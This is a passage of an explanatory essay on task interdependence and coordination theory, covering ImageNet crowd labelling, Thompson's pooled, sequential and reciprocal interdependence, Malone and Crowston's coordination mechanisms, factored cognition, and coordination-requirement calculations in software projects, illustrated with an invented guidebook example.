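# When divided work needs managers: task interdependence and coordination theory, from crowd work to factored cognition

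## Divided work and the job of coordinating it

People do most large tasks in pieces. Splitting a task into parts that different workers can do is called decomposition, and it usually creates a second job: making the parts fit together. Organization theorists have studied that second job for decades. Computer scientists faced it when they spread programs across many processors, and AI researchers face it now when they give one problem to many AI agents.

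The amount of coordination that divided work needs varies greatly. Tens of thousands of strangers separately sorted millions of photographs into categories for the ImageNet dataset, with nobody directing them as they worked. People can't build a software application this way.

The ImageNet workers came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in late 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). It once had more than 500,000 registered workers, including Kauffman (2026), who gives the figure in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Employers posted surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training work. Most of these jobs were microtasks, short and self-contained jobs that a person can do without knowing the larger project. Amazon Mechanical Turk's website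 described them as tasks "that can each be accomplished independently".

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe turning photo-sorting into work of this kind. They took their categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English concepts, and used search engines to collect over 10,000 candidate images for each category. Only about one search result in ten was right, so people had to check the images. Each worker saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the category and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers judged each image independently, and an algorithm combined their votes.

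The number of votes depended on the category. At least ten people first voted on a sample of images from each category, and the researchers used those votes to calculate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. If two people voted yes and nobody voted no, there was a 97% chance that the picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so possible Burmese cats were shown to more voters. An independent group checked 80 categories that the researchers had sampled and found that an average of 99.7% of the images were correct. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, put the workforce at 49,000 people from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. They had first planned to rely on undergraduates, and they calculated that one person labelling two images a second would have needed about 19 years.

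In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick worked with expert ecologists to check 13,450 wild-animal images from a widely used part of ImageNet, and found that 12% were labeled wrong. They also found that many of the animal classes were ill-defined or overlapped. A worker who sees one definition at a time is unlikely to notice that two overlap, however carefully they look at the pictures.

In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues wanted online freelancers to produce apps and games. In their pilots, they hired experts and gave them a workflow, a sequence of tasks and handoffs fixed before work begins. The pilots kept failing because nobody could break the goals down completely in advance. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the freelancers were experts. However, the paper reports the pilots only as background to its main design, which organized freelancers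 in hierarchies, and didn't compare the two in a controlled way. In a later project of theirs, a team was building an app for ambulance crews when user feedback revealed that the design had to change to handle the most serious injuries. The redesign required fifteen new tasks that probably no one could have planned on the first day.

Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues argued in *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013) that voting and other ways of pooling independent judgments cannot accomplish complex work, because such work has dependencies and changing requirements and needs several kinds of expertise.

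### A guidebook with three kinds of parts

A dependency, or interdependence, exists when how or when one part of the work is done affects another part. Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so where there are no dependencies, there is nothing to coordinate. A coordination mechanism is anything that manages a dependency, such as a rule, a schedule, a shared document, a conversation or a manager.

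An invented example helps here. Suppose a town hires a group of freelancers to produce a 120-page guidebook.

The book has 60 restaurant listings. Each writer gets the name of a restaurant, a template and a word count, and at the end somebody puts the listings in alphabetical order. The 60 listings form 1,770 possible pairs, but the writers don't have to coordinate on any of them. Without the word count, they would be competing for pages, and a long review of the fish restaurant would leave less room for the bakery. The listings are independent partly because restaurants can be described separately and partly because somebody set a word count.

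The book's text also has to pass through several hands. A writer drafts it, an editor corrects it and a designer lays it out. The editor depends on the writer and the designer on the editor, in one direction only, and a schedule with deadlines takes care of most of that. (If the designer starts sending pages back for cuts, the dependency runs both ways and the schedule is no longer enough.)

The guidebook's five walking routes share a map and a 120-page limit. If the writer of the harbour walk adds a detour to a lighthouse, the map has to show it. That may mean redrawing the map at a smaller scale, which would make the street names on the old-town walk too small to read. The detour also takes an extra page, so another walk has to lose one. Five routes make only ten pairs, but a change to either route in a pair can affect the other, and a writer looking at one route cannot tell whether changing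 it will cause problems elsewhere.

Organization theorists describe these patterns with terms from James Thompson's 1967 work. The listings show pooled interdependence; the drafting, editing and layout show sequential interdependence; and the routes and map show reciprocal interdependence.

### What a manager does

A manager, or central coordinator, is a person or program with an overview of the parts and the authority to divide, assign, revise and combine them. The role covers three functions that are easy to confuse: dividing the work, deciding how to handle exceptions and combining the results.

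To divide the guidebook, somebody has to decide that there will be five routes, that the map is a separate job, and who does what. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, count splitting goals into tasks and matching tasks to people among the problems that every organization has to solve. They add that the solutions need not come from anyone with formal authority. They also distinguish two causes of failure, since people may lack the motivation to do their part or the information to fit it to everyone else's. The guidebook can fail from a lack of information alone, because five honest, well-paid writers can each do a good job and still hand in routes that add up to more pages than the book has.

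An exception is a situation that the plan or rules do not cover, so someone must decide what to do. Suppose the town closes a footbridge that two of the walks cross. Both writers need a new way over the river, and if they choose separately, they may send everybody down the same narrow lane. Disagreement among the ImageNet voters was not an exception, because the researchers had expected it and had a rule for it, which was to ask more people. A worker who noticed that two categories overlapped would have found an exception, but could not have reported it by marking pictures as matching or not matching. Kittur and colleagues wrote that crowd workers who take their instructions from software will need to be able to "raise exceptions" and to halt and restart the process.

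Combining the parts ranges from trivial to very hard. A program can sort the listings and count the votes. The routes are harder to combine. If they run four pages too long, whoever combines them has to cut something, and the cut may change where a walk goes, which changes the map. So combining parts that constrain one another often means revisiting how the work was divided.

On this view, it is only half true that no one was in charge of ImageNet. The researchers divided the work before it began, used a voting rule to settle the disagreements they had foreseen, and combined the answers with an algorithm. But nobody made decisions about the parts while the work was under way. The contrast with the app then depends on how much of a manager's job people can finish beforehand, and what they can do about the rest.

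### Three responses to coupled work

Parts are coupled when each constrains the other, as the routes and the map do. There are three ways to handle coupled parts, and people arguing about managers go wrong when they treat the first as the only one.

The town can add a manager, an editor who sees all five routes and the map and may overrule any writer. The editor can deal with a closed footbridge even if no rule covers it. But the writers now have to wait for one person to decide on every change, and that person has to understand all five routes well enough to judge between them.

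The writers can use another coordination mechanism, in which nobody has authority over anybody else. For example, each route gets exactly eight pages, and all the writers use one shared map, so everybody sees the lighthouse detour as soon as it appears. This is quick and takes little effort, but the eight-page rule is rigid. It applies even where one walk deserves ten pages and another needs only six.

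It can also leave that part of the book undivided and give one writer the five routes and the map. The routes and the map still depend on each other, but one writer can adjust the map to the lighthouse in a minute, without a meeting. According to *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020), the classic theorists expected managers to design jobs this way, putting the most strongly linked subtasks together in one job and leaving only the weaker links between jobs to be handled by rules or mutual adjustment. But the combined job has to be small enough for one worker, and a manager can only group subtasks by the links that are visible before the work starts. Raveendran and colleagues argue that in much present-day work the dependencies are not fully known by then.

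The distinction affects what evidence can prove. If the freelancers fail on their own and succeed once the town hires an editor, that shows an editor was enough, but not that the book needed one. The shared map or a single writer for all five walks might have worked as well.

### Splitting questions

Some AI researchers hope to divide thinking much as Mechanical Turk divided labelling. Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into subtasks that can be solved without the wider context. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organization Ought, describes "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who do not know the big picture. The idea interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because it might let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, if hard questions can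 be split into parts that people can check.

Ought ties the idea to iterated distillation and amplification, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on many small steps of human reasoning. It introduces factored cognition with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 subtasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and, in the next version, 100 assistants of its own. The idealized form of this arrangement is called HCH. Because the copies are exactly as capable and motivated as you are, the thought experiment assumes away the problem of motivation and leaves the problem of information, which is why the five honest route writers failed. The time limit also restricts the option of not dividing the work. If a set of interdependent considerations takes one person three days to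 think through, no copy can work through all of it in fifteen minutes, so the tree of copies has to either split the set somewhere or handle the dependencies another way.

Designers of AI systems already borrow from crowd work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), for example, draws on 107 papers to map the design choices for crowd workflows and for chains of calls to a language model.

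### Four accounts of when coordination needs a manager

Organization theory has several answers to the question of why some divided work runs without a manager and some does not.

In Thompson's account, coordination depends on how work flows between the parts. Parts that feed into each other need closer coordination, which takes more effort, than parts that somebody merely collects at the end. Malone and Crowston hold that the kind of dependency matters most. Each kind can be handled by several possible mechanisms, and a manager's decision is only one of them. A third account explains coordination by uncertainty and specialization. Jay Galbraith, as Zammuto et al. (2007) summarize him in *Information Technology and the Changing Fabric of Organization*, saw the form of an organization as a response to the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization has.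 Others added that specialists who see a problem differently need somebody to reconcile their views. In a fourth account, coordination depends on what workers know about each other, because people who can predict one another's actions may be able to coordinate with little or no communication.

The four accounts treat the closed footbridge differently. Thompson would have the two route writers adjust to each other, because their routes depend on each other. Malone and Crowston would ask what the routes share (the lane, the map and the pages) and look for a mechanism to coordinate each one. Galbraith would want to know how many more such surprises to expect, since an editor who is a waste of money for one closed bridge may be indispensable for thirty. On the fourth account, there may be nothing left for an editor to do if each writer already knows that the other always takes the north bank.

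## The view that the flow of work decides

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James Thompson, a professor of business administration and sociology at Indiana University, tried to explain why complex organizations such as hospitals, factories and armies have such different structures. He started from uncertainty, which comes partly from outside an organization and partly from its own units, because a unit that depends on another can't be sure what it will get or when. He concluded that the way work flows between units determines how they have to coordinate, and that this determines which units belong together.

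Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, remarked that few people still read Thompson's book. Most students know it from citations, and the three types of interdependence get more attention than the propositions they were meant to illustrate. The types matter to the argument because Thompson specified how each one is coordinated and how much effort that takes.

### Matching the mechanism to the flow

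When interdependence is pooled, no work passes between the units. The guidebook is worse if the bakery listing never arrives, but the other 59 writers don't have to do anything about it.

When interdependence is sequential, a mistake at one step affects the later ones. If a writer hands in 400 words on the bakery instead of 100, the editor has to cut the extra 300, and if the editor doesn't, the designer has to find space for them.

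When interdependence is reciprocal, a unit's output comes back to it through other units. After the lighthouse detour shrinks the map, the harbour writer may have to describe a turning that the old map showed clearly. The old-town writer may have to add a similar description, despite having changed nothing.

Thompson matched standardization to the pooled type, plans to the sequential type and mutual adjustment to the reciprocal type. Standardization means fixed rules, like the listings' template, and a plan can be as simple as the schedule for editing and layout. A schedule can set when the harbour walk goes to the mapmaker, but not what the mapmaker should do about a lighthouse that nobody had planned for. That information emerges only during the work, and the people doing the work have it first. In mutual adjustment, they pass the information to each other and change what they are doing.

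Thompson's simple account explains why a voting rule was enough for the ImageNet workers, who had pooled interdependence, and why the pilots of Valentine and colleagues failed. The pilots relied on a fixed workflow, which is a plan, for apps whose parts kept feeding back into each other. On Thompson's account, a plan is a sensible mechanism, but it doesn't suit that kind of work.

### Why coordination gets dearer

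The types are cumulative. Raveendran and colleagues describe them as a Guttman scale, a ranking in which anything with a higher property also has all the lower ones. Units with reciprocal interdependence therefore also have sequential and pooled interdependence. The guidebook's walks are reciprocally interdependent because they affect each other through the map, sequentially because they go to the editor and then the designer, and pooled because they all contribute to one book. So the walk writers need the template and the schedule as well as the conversations with the mapmaker.

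The effort of coordinating also rises with how often it has to be repeated. The town writes the template once, and it would work for 600 listings as well as 60. Somebody has to redo the schedule whenever a writer is late. Mutual adjustment takes time at every change, and the people adjusting have to make decisions as well as exchange news. The time needed also grows quickly with the size of the group. Five walk writers and a mapmaker make 15 pairs who might need to talk, and doubling the group to 12 makes 66.

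### Who should sit with whom

If mutual adjustment is the mechanism that takes the most effort, an organization should arrange people so that it happens over short distances and among few of them. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's rules for doing this. Organizations first group reciprocally interdependent positions in a unit that is local and "conditionally autonomous", meaning that it runs its own affairs within limits. Where there is no reciprocal interdependence, they group sequentially interdependent positions. Only where there is neither do they group people by similarity, so that one set of rules can cover them all.

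The order matters when the groupings compete. Thompson's rule puts the mapmaker with the five walk writers, the editor next to the designer, and the listing writers in their own group under the template. If the town grouped people by the kind of work they do, it would instead put all the writers in one room and the mapmaker in another with the designer, since both draw.

Any grouping leaves some interdependence between groups. The mapmaker and the designer are now in different groups, but the book still needs one typeface and one set of colours. Thompson expected organizations to handle these shared needs with rules that apply across groups, and with liaison positions that link the groups to the rule-makers. For other interdependence remaining between groups, he expected them to use committees if it was sequential and task forces or project groups if it was reciprocal.

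Sometimes the reciprocal part is too big for one group. Suppose the town decides on thirty walks in three districts and forms a team of walk writers for each. A few walks cross from one district into another. Under Thompson's rule, the town then joins the three teams into a larger group, again as local and autonomous as possible. If that isn't enough, it can repeat the step. This produces a hierarchy from the bottom up, in which each level handles the dependencies that the level below couldn't.

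### How the argument fared against data

Miner, in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, counts 59 numbered propositions and 34 subsidiary ones in Thompson's theory and calls them conceptual. Thompson did not draw them from a survey of organizations, and others had to test them.

Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) studied 120 work units in a large government employment-security agency. They sorted the units by how difficult their tasks were and how much the tasks varied, and predicted three structures: systematized, service and group modes. The data supported the classification. However, the study tests uncertainty more than work flow, since a task can be difficult and variable without depending on anyone else's work.

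Van De Ven, Delbecq and Koenig introduced the idea of work flow in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (1976), and added a fourth type, team interdependence, above Thompson's three. Rice, Zackrison and Seibold explain in *Coordination* that the first three types allow people to work separately or in turn, while people in a team work jointly and at the same time, like players in a match. In the guidebook example, work on the walks is reciprocal if drafts go back and forth between the writers and the mapmaker. It becomes team work if all six sit round a table and draw the routes together.

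Victor and Blackburn (1987) report in *Interdependence* that the 1976 study found that more interdependent units made more use of horizontal communication and unscheduled meetings, and less use of rules, plans and communication up and down the hierarchy. This supports Thompson's matching rule but fits slightly less well with the cumulative scale, on which the most interdependent units should still need their rules. However, a unit could keep all its rules and rely on them for a smaller share of its coordination.

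Other studies that Victor and Blackburn collected mostly agree. In the Aston studies, which compared organizations, interdependence went with more local authority and less formality. Hrebiniak (1974) found more participation in decisions, fewer rules and looser supervision where interdependence was higher. But Mohr (1971) found no relationship between interdependence and participative supervision, and Lynch (1974) found that interdependent units had more rules. Raveendran and colleagues also report mixed results from later tests of theories that built on Thompson.

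These are mostly correlations between how units work and how they coordinate. They suggest that organizations behave roughly as Thompson's propositions predict, but they don't show that a unit would have done worse with another mechanism.

They also treat a unit's interdependence as fairly fixed, and on a project it may not be. Adler (1995), in *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, studied how design and manufacturing departments worked together on development projects in nine printed circuit board operations and four aircraft tubing operations. The departments used standards, schedules, mutual adaptation and teams, much as the earlier theorists had described, but the coordination they needed typically changed over the life of a project. The guidebook's mapmaker and writers would likewise adjust to each other for weeks, but once the map went to the printer, any further change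 to a walk would have to fit the map.

### What exactly is interdependent?

Thompson wrote about the flow of work between units such as branches and plants. Later researchers applied his types to individuals and single tasks, and the meaning of "interdependence" became less clear. Staudenmayer (1997), in *Managing Multiple Interdependencies in Large Scale Software Development Projects*, complains that Thompson uses a single label for exchanges of resources, information and products as well as "contingencies of action". Thompson treats interdependence as part of the technology, whereas James March and Herbert Simon, in a 1958 book, had treated it as part of how people behave, a "felt need for joint decision-making".

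How much people talk may not match how much their work depends on each other's. The old-town writer may feel no need to talk to the harbour writer, although the map connects their walks, and two listing writers may talk every day because they like each other. If a researcher measures interdependence by asking people how often they confer, finding that it goes with a lot of meetings is close to circular, because meetings are a way of conferring.

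Raveendran and colleagues separate what people do, what they want and what they know. For the first, task interdependence, they adopt a definition that leaves people out altogether: two tasks are interdependent if the value of doing each one changes depending on whether the other is done. The harbour walk and the map pass this test whether two people make them or one person makes both. Goal interdependence concerns what people want and how the organization rewards them. If the town pays by the page, five walk writers have a reason to fight over the page limit, and a bonus for the whole book gives them a reason to give way. Knowledge interdependence concerns who needs to know what somebody else knows, as when only the harbour writer knows that the lighthouse path floods at high tide. (Epistemic interdependence, where one worker must predict another's actions, is a separate idea.)

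Thompson combined these in his scheme. Raveendran and colleagues point out that reciprocal interdependence already includes a need to share knowledge, because mutual adjustment consists of exchanging information. Combining these things may have done little harm in 1967, if jobs were well defined and each came with its own goals and skills. It is more of a problem when people work out their tasks as they go, because the goals and knowledge may then come before the task structure.

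### Measuring it

Thompson's scale ranks the types of interdependence but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Joseph McCann and Jay Galbraith asked in 1981, "are three pooled interdependencies greater or less than one reciprocal interdependency?" The question is harder for the guidebook, which has 60 listings and only a handful of walks. Any pair of walks ranks as more interdependent than any pair of listings, but the scale can't show whether the walks involve more interdependence in total than the listings.

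McCann and Diane Ferry had proposed in 1979 to measure interdependence instead by adding up how many kinds of resource two units exchange, how much of each, how often, how valuable the resources are, and how soon losing them would affect a unit. Victor and Blackburn object that this leaves out the reciprocal part of interdependence. A production unit may need its materials at particular times, so that a delivery on the wrong day does as much damage as no delivery. The old-town writer has the same problem if the new map arrives the day after the text is finished.

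Victor and Blackburn's own measure comes from social psychology. They divide the things that affect a unit's results into three. Reflexive control (RC) is what the unit gains or loses by its own action. Fate control (FC) is what it gains or loses by another unit's action, whatever it does itself. Behaviour control (BC) is what depends on the two actions fitting together. A unit's dependence is then

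dependence = (FC² + BC²) / (RC² + FC² + BC²)

and runs from 0 to 1. Units with pooled interdependence have only reflexive control, so they score 0. Adding fate control gives the sequential type, and adding behaviour control gives the reciprocal type.

In their example, a sales manager and a credit manager each approve or reject an order. Each manager has 6 points at stake in their own decision and 3 in the other's. With a reliable customer, both want both approvals. With a doubtful customer, the sales manager wants approvals and the credit manager wants rejections. The formula gives each manager a dependence of 9/45, or 0.2, for either customer. But a second index, which runs from −1 for opposed interests to +1 for shared ones, is +0.8 for the reliable customer and −0.8 for the doubtful one.

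Thompson had assumed that conflict rises in proportion to interdependence, but in this example interdependence stays the same while conflict goes from very low to very high. Victor and Blackburn therefore predict that more interdependence calls for more sideways coordination, such as teams, while more conflict calls for more hierarchy. In support, they cite bargaining experiments in which people were more willing to bring in a third party as their interests diverged. The prediction remained a hypothesis because nobody had yet measured the indices inside an organization, and an attempt to estimate their components from reports by car dealers and distributors had run into serious reliability problems.

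### Interdependence that somebody chose

The person who divides the work partly decides how interdependent it will be, which is another difficulty for Thompson that better measurement would not remove. The five walks affect each other so much because they share a map. The town could instead print five small maps, one for each walk, at whatever scale suits it. Including the lighthouse would then no longer leave less room for the old town's street names, and the walks would affect each other mainly through the page limit and the occasional shared bridge. Visitors would no longer see how the walks connect, which may or may not matter to them.

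Ruth Wageman made this argument in a 1995 study of maintenance and repair teams at Xerox, which Raveendran and colleagues discuss. An organization can give each person a separate part of the job, train everyone to do the whole job together, or mix the two. Across several studies, Wageman found that people whose tasks were more interdependent cooperated and helped each other more. A manager might therefore add interdependence on purpose, which would make little sense if it were only a drawback.

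Staudenmayer found something similar in six large software projects at Microsoft and Lucent, based on 71 interviews, observation and project documents. The best-performing projects treated the pattern of dependencies as something to design. They made decisions early to simplify coordination and dealt with the most important dependencies first. The weaker approach was to react to each problem locally as it came up. Six projects can't establish that the approach caused the success, and Staudenmayer presents the link as a hypothesis. The teams also couldn't redesign everything, because older technology and existing departments fixed some of the dependencies.

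Economists have reached a related position. Dessein and Santos (2003), in *The Demand for Coordination*, model coordination problems as a result of how an organization sets up its jobs. The organization can coordinate beforehand with rules and narrow tasks, or afterwards with communication and broad jobs. In their model, specialization is limited mainly by how much discretion employees have, rather than by how important coordination is.

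This weakens the claim that work flow *determines* structure, since some of the work flow is a decision about structure. The matching rule still holds, because once the town has chosen a single map, it has to manage the walks that affect one another through that map, and a template won't do that.

### Mutual adjustment without a manager

The mechanism at the top of Thompson's scale is mutual adjustment, which is different from a manager. The scale therefore doesn't run from work that needs no manager to work that needs a strong one, though it is easy to misread it that way.

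Mintzberg, in *The Structuring of Organizations*, lists mutual adjustment and direct supervision as separate mechanisms. Under mutual adjustment, the people doing the work keep control of it and coordinate by talking informally. Under direct supervision, one person takes responsibility for the work of others, instructs them and monitors what they do. Rice and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which mutual adjustment takes place inside a group while it works and direction from somebody outside the group is a different mechanism.

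In Mintzberg's example of an imaginary pottery studio, two potters coordinate by talking, and so do five. With seven, there are 21 pairs of people, and accidents follow. Somebody trips over a pail of glaze, and a batch of hanging planters is glazed fuchsia by mistake. The owner then appoints a studio manager because the number of people has grown. The flow of work hasn't changed, since the clay still goes from wedging to forming to glazing to firing in a largely sequential process.

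At the other end, Mintzberg considers the first project to put a man on the moon, which involved thousands of specialists. At the outset, nobody was sure what would have to be done. Such a project uses every coordination mechanism, including managers, but Mintzberg thinks its success depends mainly on the specialists' ability to adapt to one another.

Thompson's own propositions support this. The group that contains the reciprocal work is supposed to be conditionally autonomous, meaning that somebody may set the conditions but the group itself adjusts the work. Thompson also expected organizations to judge a unit that works by mutual adjustment by how much confidence the units around it express. For a unit governed by rules, they check whether it follows the rules, and for a unit on a schedule, whether it fills its quota.

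So a job doesn't necessarily need a manager just because two parts of it are reciprocally interdependent. When the footbridge closes, the two walk writers whose routes cross it can call each other. The case for a manager needs a further premise, one that doesn't follow from the flow of work. There might be too many writers for everybody to keep in touch, as in the pottery studio, or the writers might want different things, as Victor and Blackburn suggest.

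A project can use both. Staudenmayer quotes an account of the design of the Boeing 777, in which five thousand engineers kept changing parts that had to fit around each other. At the end of each of six stages, a manager ordered a freeze of a few days, when nobody could design anything new and the engineers compared their parts with everybody else's. The manager decided when this happened, but the engineers worked out the remaining clashes themselves. Between freezes, one senior structures engineer searched a building for a hydraulics engineer to agree on where to put a bracket, a problem that a good staff directory might have solved as well as a manager.

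## The view that managers are one way among many to handle dependencies

Thompson paired each kind of work flow with one mechanism, but Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston thought people could manage most dependencies in several ways, including asking a manager to decide. Their coordination theory borrows from economics, computer science and organization theory, because they believed researchers in these fields kept meeting the same coordination problems without recognizing them.

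Malone and Crowston (1990), in *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work*, started from a dictionary definition of coordination, "the act of working together harmoniously", and narrowed it to managing the interdependencies between activities that serve a goal. They had once thought coordination needed at least two people but dropped that condition. For example, a writer who does both the harbour walk and the map still has to make them agree.

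The dependencies in this theory are between activities, while Thompson's are between units. Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, a review of the theory's first ten years, argue that focusing on activities makes it easier to work out what changes when someone else takes over a job.

### The dependencies and what can manage them

Suppose the guidebook has one photographer, and all five walk writers want pictures. Malone and Crowston list five ways to allocate a shared resource like this, and only one needs a manager. The photographer could take requests as they arrive (first come, first served) or start with the walks that are due first (priority order). Each writer could have one day (a budget), or an editor could decide (a manager's decision). Or each writer could get 100 points to bid with, so that anyone who badly wants the lighthouse at sunset has to give up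 something else.

Assigning people to tasks is a version of the same problem, since a worker's time is limited too. Malone and Smith used mathematical models to compare ways of assigning tasks. In one, everybody sends their information to a central decision-maker, who hands out the tasks. In another, whoever has a task announces it, possible workers bid, and the announcer picks one. The centralized schemes needed fewer messages to coordinate the work than the decentralized markets did, but were more vulnerable when a processor failed.

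When one activity produces something that another uses, Malone and Crowston see up to three dependencies.

- **Prerequisite.** The designer can't lay out a walk before the editor has finished it. The editor can send a message when it is ready, or everyone can follow a schedule. Managers often track such work and chase whoever is late. Malone and Crowston suggest letting everyone on the project see the status of every task, which might make the chasing less important.
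- **Transfer.** The text has to get from the editor to the designer, and may have to wait somewhere in between. The editor can build up a stock of finished listings so that the designer never runs out, or deliver each one just in time.
- **Usability.** The designer has to be able to use what arrives. A standard such as the listings' template can ensure this. The writer can also ask the designer what would help, or the two can work on the page together.

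Crowston and colleagues illustrate the range of options with a restaurant, where the waiters need to know when food is ready. A cook can shout, ring a bell, switch on a numbered light or page the waiter. If the kitchen gives no signal, the waiters have to keep walking back to look.

A simultaneity constraint means that two activities must happen at the same time, as in a meeting, or must not, as with updates to a bank account. Suppose two programs add deposits of $50 and $30 to an account holding $100. If both read the balance before either writes the new one, the account ends up with $150 or $130 instead of $180. Programmers prevent this without a supervisor by using a lock that makes the second program wait for the first to finish.

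The last item on the list is the relation between a task and its subtasks. Somebody has to choose a goal and break it into activities, which is traditionally a manager's job. Malone and Crowston point out that this can also happen from the bottom up, when people notice that their current work could serve a new goal with small additions. A group can also decide by voting or consensus. But for this dependency their table lists goal selection and task decomposition, which are the work to be done rather than alternative ways of doing it. Of a manager's three functions, dividing the work has the fewest substitutes in the theory.

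### Flow, sharing and fit

The list later shrank to three types of dependency. Malone and Crowston were helping to build a handbook of business processes, described in *Tools for inventing organizations* (Malone, Crowston and colleagues, 1999), and needed a way to sort what they collected. In a flow dependency, one activity produces something that another uses. In a sharing dependency, activities use the same resource. In a fit dependency, activities produce parts that have to work together. The P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* page gives the hypothesis that every dependency is a combination or special case of these three.

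The guidebook's walks have all three kinds of dependency. They share the page limit, they flow to the editor and designer, and they have to fit the map. Thompson would call the walks reciprocally interdependent and prescribe mutual adjustment. Under the later scheme, the town could manage the page limit with an eight-page rule and the flow with a schedule, and use conversations only to make the walks fit the map.

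Fit is probably the hardest to manage. Crowston and colleagues describe large software systems with hundreds of features, each with its own team, where a change to one feature can unexpectedly affect another. The other team may find out only when its feature breaks. Telling everyone about every change would overwhelm them. Designers can instead restrict how the parts interact, so that most changes affect only one part.

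### How a manufacturer changed its software

Crowston applied the theory to a minicomputer manufacturer, in a study that began in 1989 and appeared in 1997 as *A Coordination Theory Approach to Organizational Process Design*. The group he studied maintained the core of an operating system, about a million lines of code. In 16 interviews with 12 people, he asked what information each person received, from whom, what they did with it, and whom they told afterwards.

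*The bug fixing process in proprietary and Free/Libre Open Source Software* (Crowston, 2005) recounts the study. A customer reported a problem to a response centre, where staff looked for it in a database of known bugs. If the problem was new, a marketing engineer tried to reproduce it and worked out which module, or section of the program, was at fault. The report then went to the engineer who owned that module, who wrote a fix, discussed it with the owners of any other modules it affected, and got management's approval. Finally, an integration group rebuilt and tested the whole system.

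Much of this work manages dependencies rather than fixing problems. Searching the database stops two people from solving the same problem. Passing the report along gets it to someone able to do the task. Testing and approval check that the next person can use the result. Each module had one owner, so two engineers never had to change the same code at once, but one engineer might have a long queue while another had nothing to do.

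Crowston also looked for dependencies that nobody was managing. The company kept a library of 800 to 900 documents describing how modules connected, and tracked about 1,000 people who had asked for copies so it could warn them of changes. But programmers borrowed documents or copied each other's code, and engineers relied mostly on memory to decide whom to warn. This worked badly between divisions. In one case, the developers of a word processor and the developers of the operating system didn't know about each other, and the word processor began crashing the system after a low-level function it used was changed.

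Having listed the dependencies, Crowston could substitute other mechanisms for managing them. For example, any free engineer could take the next bug and change whatever modules it involved, and a new support group at the company began to work this way. This balanced the workload but created a new dependency, because two engineers could open the same file, so the company added a system that let only one engineer check out a file at a time. Engineers could also bid for bugs. If managers nearly always approved changes, work could continue while they decided, or more thorough testing could replace their approval.

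Crowston later compared the company with Linux, an operating system that thousands of developers around the world have worked on. Linux developers mostly chose their own bugs. Their software let several people change the same file and flagged the conflicts afterwards. No manager handled either dependency. But the project's founder, Linus Torvalds, still decided what went into each official release. Under the original process, he was so overloaded that fixes got lost and their authors had to resend them. One developer complained that "Linus doesn't scale". Better tracking software later eased the problem, and Torvalds kept the final say.

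Linux shows that a project can use a manager for one dependency and not for another, but it doesn't show which arrangement works better. Crowston didn't test the alternative designs against each other. AcaWiki's *A coordination theory approach to organizational process design* reports that he judged them by interviews and by what the company later did.

### Calculating who needs to coordinate

Crowston found dependencies by asking people, and people forget. Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb proposed calculating them from a project's records in *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006). In the notation of *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, the formula is

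CR = A × D × Aᵀ

A records who does which task, D records which tasks depend on each other, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The result, CR (coordination requirements), shows which people need to coordinate with each other.

Suppose Ana writes the harbour walk and Ben writes the listings. Carla draws the map and also helps Ben.

| A | Harbour walk | Map | Listings |
|---|---|---|---|
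| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The walk and the map depend on each other, and the listings depend on neither. Each task also gets a 1 against itself, because two people doing the same task have to coordinate.

| D | Harbour walk | Map | Listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour walk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Map | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Listings | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying A by D shows which tasks each person's work touches. Ana's row becomes (1, 1, 0), for the walk and the map. Ben's stays (0, 0, 1), and Carla's is (1, 1, 1). Multiplying the result by Aᵀ then shows who does those tasks. The entry for Ana and Carla comes from multiplying (1, 1, 0) by Carla's row of A, (0, 1, 1), entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

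| CR | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The entries off the diagonal, which pairs people with themselves, show that Carla needs to coordinate with both Ana and Ben, who don't need to coordinate with each other. If Ana took over the map and Carla only helped with the listings, Ana would no longer need to coordinate with anybody. The calculation also shows what coordination the town would avoid by giving the walk and its map to the same person.

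Congruence is the share of these requirements that actual coordination meets. If Ben talks to both Ana and Carla, but Ana and Carla never speak, congruence is one half. Ben's conversations with Ana don't count because the two of them aren't required to coordinate.

Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), measured congruence at two companies, one with 114 developers making a data storage system and the other with 380 making software for cars. The researchers treated files as tasks, and counted two files as dependent on each other if developers had tended to change them together. They counted two developers as coordinating if both were in the same team or, on a separate measure, at the same site. For the storage company, the researchers could also see who had commented on the same change request and who had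 discussed it in online chat.

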